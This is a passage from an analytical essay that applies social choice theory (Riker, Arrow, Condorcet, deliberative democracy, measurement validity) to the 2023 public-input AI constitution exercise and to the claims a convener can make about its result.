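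The method is therefore best used to choose among rules that the convener already considers fair. A convener that has decided every opinion group should have a say, for example, can consider only rules that guarantee this and then pick the most consistent one. Berker and colleagues allow for such restrictions.

### Putting the text back to participants

The last step is to ask people about the finished constitution. A vote for or against it would show whether they find it acceptable, but not whether they prefer it to other texts that the same votes could have produced. The final votes in Collective Dialogues had this limitation. If defensible procedures produce mostly the same list, each version might pass such a vote easily.

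A better test would be to show people two versions that differ only in the sensitive principles, in random order, and ask which one they would prefer an AI system to follow. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a 54% to 46% result would show a clear preference. The convener could also ask about each sensitive principle separately. Polis participants typically cast around 30 votes, so they could realistically vote on 20 sensitive principles, but voting on all 75 would probably take too long.

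It would be useful to include both the original participants and a new sample in a second vote. The original participants know what they meant by their statements, so they can judge whether the editors preserved the meaning. New participants can show whether the text appeals to people who had no part in writing it. Reaching the original participants may be difficult, because Polis is designed for easy access and tracks identities poorly. Gelauff found that on average only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably returned to the same conversation. Those who return may also be those who enjoyed it most. A convener who plans a second vote should therefore set up a way to recontact participants when recruiting them, which is easier through a survey company than through a public link.

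The convener should also announce in advance what it will do with the answers. For example, it could commit to removing a principle if most people prefer the version without it. Otherwise, it could claim public approval when the vote is favourable but dismiss an unfavourable vote as only advisory.

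## Whether the result is what participants want

Anthropic and CIP told participants in 2023 that they wanted their AI to behave "in line with the public's values". A convener who tests every defensible procedure still has to decide whether the votes justify a claim like that.

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker made the best-known argument that votes can't justify such claims. He argued that the outcome of a vote doesn't reveal what a group of people wants. Riker was writing about elections and legislatures, but much of his argument and some of the replies to it also apply to constitutions for AI.

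### Riker's argument

As the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* explains, Riker defined populism by two propositions. The will of the people ought to be policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. He attacked this view in three steps:

1. Fair voting rules can produce different outcomes from the same preferences.
2. No rule is uniquely fair, because every rule violates some reasonable standard of fairness.
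3. Therefore, nobody can read the outcome of a vote as the will of the people.

The claim that no rule is uniquely fair rests on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow set out a few modest conditions for combining people's rankings of three or more options. For example, if everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that no rule can meet these conditions for every possible set of preferences unless it always follows the same person's preferences.

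Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three ways for an AI to handle a risky request:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Refuse | Help with a warning | Help freely |
| B | Help with a warning | Help freely | Refuse |
| C | Help freely | Refuse | Help with a warning |

Two-thirds of participants prefer refusing over giving a warning, two-thirds prefer giving a warning over helping freely, and two-thirds prefer helping freely over refusing. This is a majority cycle, so whichever policy wins, two-thirds of participants prefer a particular alternative. If the convener puts the options to a vote in pairs and drops the loser each time, the option it introduces last will win.

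The political scientist Gerry Mackie, a critic of Riker, adds to the summary of the case that people can gain by misreporting their views (strategic voting), which makes the result even harder to interpret. *Can Populism Be Defended* explains that when Riker called election results arbitrary, he meant that they can't reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random.

Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He preferred a more modest view, which he called liberalism, that elections are valuable because they let voters remove officials.

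### How far the argument applies to a constitution

Fair rules can produce different constitutions, as the example of five principles and two places showed. Each rule also has a drawback. Overall approval can leave a united minority unrepresented, GAC depends on how the software groups participants, and a proportional rule can select principles that conflict.

A developer can't avoid choosing an aggregation procedure by not holding a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews evidence that training on human preferences can amount to using a particular voting rule, even when the designers intend to stay neutral. The most notable example is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in people's rankings.

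Huang and colleagues tried to make their design decisions as neutral as possible, meaning the decisions shouldn't favour particular outputs. GAC is neutral in that nobody chose it to help a particular statement, but it still favours statements the groups agree on over statements that matter greatly to one group.

Majority cycles don't arise on Polis, partly because participants never compare statements with each other. Each statement gets a score, and scores always form an order. If groups A, B and C each approved their top two policies, all three policies would have 67% approval. The policies would appear tied, even though people's preferences would still form a cycle.

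Strategic voting could have affected borderline statements in 2023. A typical statement received about 49 votes from the smaller group. Changing one of those votes from "agree" to "disagree" would have lowered the statement's GAC by about 0.017, enough to drop a statement near the cutoff below nearly 20 others. To exploit this, a participant would have needed to know the scoring rule and which statements were borderline. The opening instructions explained neither, so strategic voting was probably rare. It would be a greater concern in an exercise with a published rule and organised campaigns.

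Riker's conclusion is weakest where agreement is wide. Suppose that a share ε of voters don't agree with a statement and that every opinion group contains at least a share s of the voters. The worst case for the statement is that all the dissenters are in one group of the smallest possible size. Approval in that group is then 1 − ε/s, and everyone in the other groups agrees. Without smoothing, it follows that:

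GAC ≥ 1 − ε/s

The table gives this minimum for groups of at least 20% of voters and for groups of at least 35%, which was the smaller group's share in 2023.

| Overall approval | Lowest possible GAC, groups of at least 20% | Lowest possible GAC, groups of at least 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 85% | 0.25 | 0.57 |

A statement with 95% approval would therefore reach the 2023 threshold of 0.723 however the software divided the participants, as long as each group contained at least a fifth of them. Other fair rules would also rank it highly, so Riker's argument gives no reason to doubt that participants support it. Borderline statements in 2023 typically had 85% approval, and at that level the grouping can determine whether a statement reaches the threshold.

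The argument is therefore weak against the most popular principles, but much stronger against claims about contested questions, borderline principles or the list as a whole.

### Votes as judgements

One reply to Riker is that votes don't have to express what people want. They can also express what people believe is right. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn developed this idea in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), and Joshua Cohen did so in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). According to Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Cohen allowed that Riker might be right about a purely procedural account of the people's will. Cohen's own account has three parts:

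- A standard of correct decisions exists independently of the vote.
- People vote according to their beliefs about which decision meets that standard.
- They revise those beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

On this view, when two voting rules disagree, at least one must be wrong, but there can still be a right answer. The convener should ask which rule is more likely to produce it.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows why a vote can be good evidence. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right and their errors are independent. The majority in a group of 139 voters, the average number per statement in 2023, would be right about 88% of the time. With 1,002 voters, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter had a 45% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 139 would be right 12% of the time.

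GAC is a very strict test by this standard. If voters are right 55% of the time, a correct statement would get about 55% approval in each group and a GAC of 0.30, far below the 2023 threshold. Agreement across groups is still worth looking for, because people who think alike may rely on the same sources and make the same mistakes. Agreement between different groups is therefore better evidence than the same number of votes from one group.

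This reply suits Polis in some ways. The jury theorem doesn't require discussion, and discussion can even make people's errors less independent. The 2023 instructions asked people to vote on rules for an AI and to add one if "a good rule is missing", which sounds more like a request for a judgement than for a personal wish.

Participants had little information about how the rules would work. For example, they approved a principle on learning from mistakes even though the model couldn't learn from its conversations. It is also unclear whether a question such as how to weigh the common good against individual liberty has a correct answer. If it does, people who disagree about the answer also disagree about what would make it correct.

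### Whether discussion would help

David Miller argued in *Deliberative Democracy and Social Choice* (1992) that Riker overlooked how discussion can change preferences. People who have to give reasons to others may drop preferences they can't defend in public. Discussion can also reveal that a dispute combines several questions, which people can then settle separately.

John Dryzek and Christian List developed the argument in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003). Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences, and discussion can make some combinations less likely. For this to happen, people only have to agree on what they disagree about, not on the answer.

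In the example of the risky request, suppose discussion leads everyone to see the options as a range from cautious to permissive, with a warning in the middle. Group C likes the permissive end best, so it now prefers a warning to a refusal. The groups still have three different first choices, but the cycle is gone because a warning beats each alternative by two groups to one.

People have single-peaked preferences when each person has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority cycles then can't occur, and the option that the middle voter prefers can't lose a majority vote to any other.

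Even then, some rules can disagree. Suppose 40% of people most prefer refusal, 25% a warning and 35% free help, and everyone in the first and third groups ranks a warning second. In head-to-head votes, a warning beats refusal by 60% to 40% and free help by 65% to 35%. But if the convener counts only first choices, refusal wins.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean tested the theory in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Before and after the discussions, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common scale.

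The share tended to rise, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase, so the rise doesn't just reflect people converging on one answer. The measure needs careful interpretation because many rankings fit a given scale by chance. A given scale fits 4 of the 6 possible rankings of three options, 8 of 24 for four options, and 16 of 120 for five.

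Ingham (2013) doubts the general theory, finding neither a good theoretical reason nor solid empirical evidence to believe that deliberation has this effect.

In any case, this reply doesn't apply to the 2023 exercise. Huang and colleagues describe Polis as a platform for "online deliberation", but participants couldn't answer one another, and they suggest adding discussion between participants as a future improvement. Polis does let people propose options that the convener hadn't considered, which is one benefit Dryzek and List expect from deliberation. A participant could have suggested a compromise between the common good and individual liberty, but couldn't have explained it to the people who might object.

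Discussion might also have changed what participants wanted. A convener who values considered opinions would welcome that, but would then have to say that the constitution reflects participants' views after discussion, which may differ from the wider public's.

### How often fair rules disagree

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie argues that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting aren't frequent or harmful enough to undermine democracy. He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others offered as examples of cycles, including Riker's account of the origins of the American Civil War, and found almost all of the empirical claims mistaken.

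The blog post *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* makes a similar objection, which is that Riker showed only that manipulation is logically possible. That is a poor reason to conclude that nobody can know whether it has happened, or to dismiss every result.

How often majority cycles occur depends on how opinions are distributed. If every ranking of three options is equally likely and there are very many voters, a cycle occurs about 9% of the time. Real opinions are rarely so evenly spread, and in most elections similarities in how voters rank the options make cycles less likely.

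Of the replies to Riker, this one fits Polis best, because it needs neither a correct answer nor any discussion. The comparisons of rules by Baharav and colleagues and by Hafid and colleagues also support it, because the rules' results differed much less when people broadly agreed.

But Ingham thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case, and the reply is weaker for a constitution than for an election. An election usually chooses one winner from a few candidates, often by a clear margin. The 2023 team had to accept or reject 275 statements, many of which had almost the same score. Two rules that agreed on 95% of these decisions would still disagree on about 14 statements.

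Ingham also argues that Riker drew the wrong lesson, because the paradoxes are most troubling for models of democracy that give ordinary citizens a limited role, including Riker's own liberalism. Participants in the 2023 exercise had a very limited role: they voted once and couldn't reject or amend the result. They also couldn't remove the people who made the later decisions, so they had no equivalent of the power that Riker valued most.

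### Whether a fair procedure is enough

A convener could concede that the votes don't reveal a collective will and still defend the result as the outcome of a fair process. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) supports this approach. As Huang and colleagues summarise the paper, a fair process must not give any party an arbitrary advantage.

The philosopher John Rawls described the purest form of this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If people freely make a series of fair bets, any final distribution of money is fair, and there is no separate standard for how much each player should have won. Rawls contrasted this with a criminal trial, which can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

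Participants presumably expect the constitution to depend on their opinions, so the convener has to show how well the procedure reflects those opinions. A fair procedure isn't enough on its own, although it is for a bet. Drawing 75 of the 275 statements by lot would give nobody an arbitrary advantage, but few participants would accept a lottery as a substitute for their votes.

A procedural defence also requires the convener to commit to a scoring rule in advance, just as a coin toss is fair only if the players agree on what heads means before the coin lands.

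Gabriel's condition applies to the convener as well as to the participants. The team had an advantage because it controlled moderation, scoring and merging, and it needed good reasons for how it used that control. Keeping out spam is a good reason, but removing a popular view because the training method can't fully implement it is more debatable.

A fair process also requires organisers to do what they told participants they would do. In the instructions, the organisers said they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting constitution, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that its commercial chatbot still used the company's own constitution at the time of a *New York Times* report that October. Participants who expected to influence the product could reasonably have felt misled.

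### Whether the votes measure preferences

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach offer a different way to judge the result. They discuss constructs, qualities such as creditworthiness that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from other data. They argue that anyone who claims to measure a construct should provide evidence that the measurement works.

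Huang and colleagues accept that this applies to their project. They define alignment with public input as behaviour consistent with "a public's preferences", and describe those preferences as a latent and probably contested construct. People disagree about who counts as the public and what counts as a preference.

A preference could be someone's first reaction to a sentence, their view after discussion or their choice between two responses. These can differ for the same person. Someone might agree that AI shouldn't be scary and still want it to tell a ghost story. A convener therefore has to say which kind of preference it wants to measure before it can check whether it has done so.

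The table applies several of Jacobs and Wallach's tests to the 2023 constitution.

| Test | Question for a constitution | Evidence from 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Would a second exercise produce a similar list? | The original exercise ran once, but Klingefjord and colleagues later repeated it on Polis, so a comparison may be possible |
| Content validity | Does the list cover what people care about? | Partly, since moderation and GAC removed some subjects |
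| Convergent validity | Do other ways of asking give similar results? | Untested by Huang and colleagues, who recommend it |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score measure support rather than something else? | Doubtful in places, since a confusing sentence can score as low as an unpopular one |
| Predictive validity | Do people who approve a principle prefer responses that follow it? | Untested |
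| Consequential validity | What happens when a developer uses the result? | Less measured bias, but at least one refusal that voters may not have wanted |

Predictive validity is probably the most important of these, because a constitution exists to influence responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how a University of Washington team, funded by OpenAI's grant programme, developed a way for people to judge an AI's behaviour in particular cases. Experts identified details that affected how an AI should respond, such as the user's age. A language model then wrote versions of each case with different details, and members of the public judged the AI's responses.

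A convener could test the principle about scary responses the same way, by varying the user's age and whether the user had asked for a frightening story, then seeing when participants preferred a refusal. If they wanted refusals only for children, the convener would know that the principle was too broad.

### Majority rule and its alternatives

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the 2023 method as "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who disagreed. It cites the statements about marginalised communities and about putting the common good first as examples of disagreement between the two opinion groups.

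Neither statement entered the constitution, so the examples don't show a majority imposing its view. GAC exists partly to prevent majorities from doing so, and it can exclude even a statement that most participants support.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of having one constitution for everyone. If the roughly 112 successful statements had an average approval of 90%, the average participant would not have agreed with about 11 of them. The legal analysis suggests that people could instead set the values of the AI they use themselves, since their conversations are largely private. That would work for a principle about friendliness or creativity, but less well for one against helping with scams, which protects people other than the user.

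Social choice theory offers more precise standards. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), by Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should use the theory to decide how to combine human feedback. They discuss a requirement that near-copies of an option shouldn't affect the outcome. The 2023 team counted repeated ideas only once towards its limit of 95, which helps to meet this requirement. But similar statements can still affect the opinion groups, because each copy adds another column to the table of votes and gives its subject more influence over the map. For example, three statements about disabilities passed moderation.

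*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes judging whole AI systems by several such requirements. Adapted to the selection of statements, they give the 2023 procedure a mixed record:

- Equal treatment of voters. The outcome shouldn't depend on who cast which votes. Polis comes close, but its groups can depend on the order in which votes arrive.
- Unanimity. The procedure should include a statement that everyone supports. GAC does this for any statement that passes moderation, unless too many others also have near-perfect scores.
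- Majority support. The procedure should follow a majority. GAC deliberately doesn't when the groups are divided.
- Participation. Nobody should get a worse result by voting. With fixed groups, GAC meets this requirement, because each agreement raises a statement's score and each disagreement lowers it. But an extra voter can also change the groups, which can reverse the order of two statements.
- Proportional influence. A group with a given share of the people should influence at least that share of the decisions. GAC doesn't guarantee this.

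No convener should expect to meet all of these requirements fully, because some of them conflict. For instance, protecting a minority sometimes means overruling a majority. The requirements are useful because they make a convener explain which ones it has given up and why.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* also proposes measuring how often a system violates a requirement and comparing its output with and without public input. If people prefer the output produced without their input, something has gone wrong. The Public and Standard models would suit this test, but the 2023 raters weren't the participants, and nobody asked them which model better reflected their values.

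Finally, under the framework, people should have a say in decisions about the process, such as how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. They would also decide whether a developer should build a system for a particular use. Participants in 2023 could influence the rules for a chatbot, but not whether Anthropic made one or how it counted their votes.

### What a convener can claim

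Huang and colleagues conclude that their model "seems to reflect some of the preferences and values of everyday Americans". They acknowledge that invoking democratic legitimacy carries responsibility, and say their method doesn't give the public input into a company's organisational or governance decisions.

Elsewhere they go further and argue that low polarisation reduces the risk that subgroups will reject the principles, and that broad consensus is crucial for legitimacy. But people can approve most of the statements separately and still reject the finished text, and the team didn't ask participants about the text.

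The claims below run roughly from the easiest to justify to the hardest:

1. "Most voters in each group agreed with this sentence." This needs only the votes and the groups. It is true of every statement that met the 2023 threshold, since each had at least about 72% approval in both groups. Even at that minimum, with 49 votes, the 95% interval goes down only to about 60%.
2. "Most Americans would agree with this sentence." This needs a sample that resembles the population. The 2023 sample included only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. The claim is plausible for the most popular statements, but the evidence is strongest for people like those in the sample.
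3. "Most participants support this principle." This needs a vote on the final wording. The claim is reasonable for a principle that closely follows one statement. It is less certain for the 34 principles that came from merging, and for those whose meaning changed when the team turned a rule into a comparison.
4. "This principle doesn't depend on our choice of procedure." This needs survival counts across defensible procedures. Huang and colleagues didn't calculate any, though principles with nearly universal support would probably pass.
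5. "Participants accept this constitution." This needs a vote on the whole text, with results for each group. Collective Dialogues held such a vote on its guidelines, but the 2023 exercise didn't. A binding vote would also give people some of the power that Riker valued, because they could say no.
6. "Participants prefer this constitution to the alternatives." This needs a comparison with other texts that the same votes could have produced.
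7. "The model behaves as participants want." This needs participants to judge the model's responses, including cases where principles conflict. A good constitution doesn't guarantee it, because training may not make the model follow the text.
8. "This is the public's constitution." This needs evidence for all the earlier claims and a sample that represents everyone the claim covers. The public would also need real authority, including a say in how the process works, a commitment from the developer to use the result, and a way to amend it later. The 2023 exercise didn't meet these conditions. It would be accurate to call its result a constitution that Anthropic and CIP wrote from statements with broad support among about 1,000 American adults.
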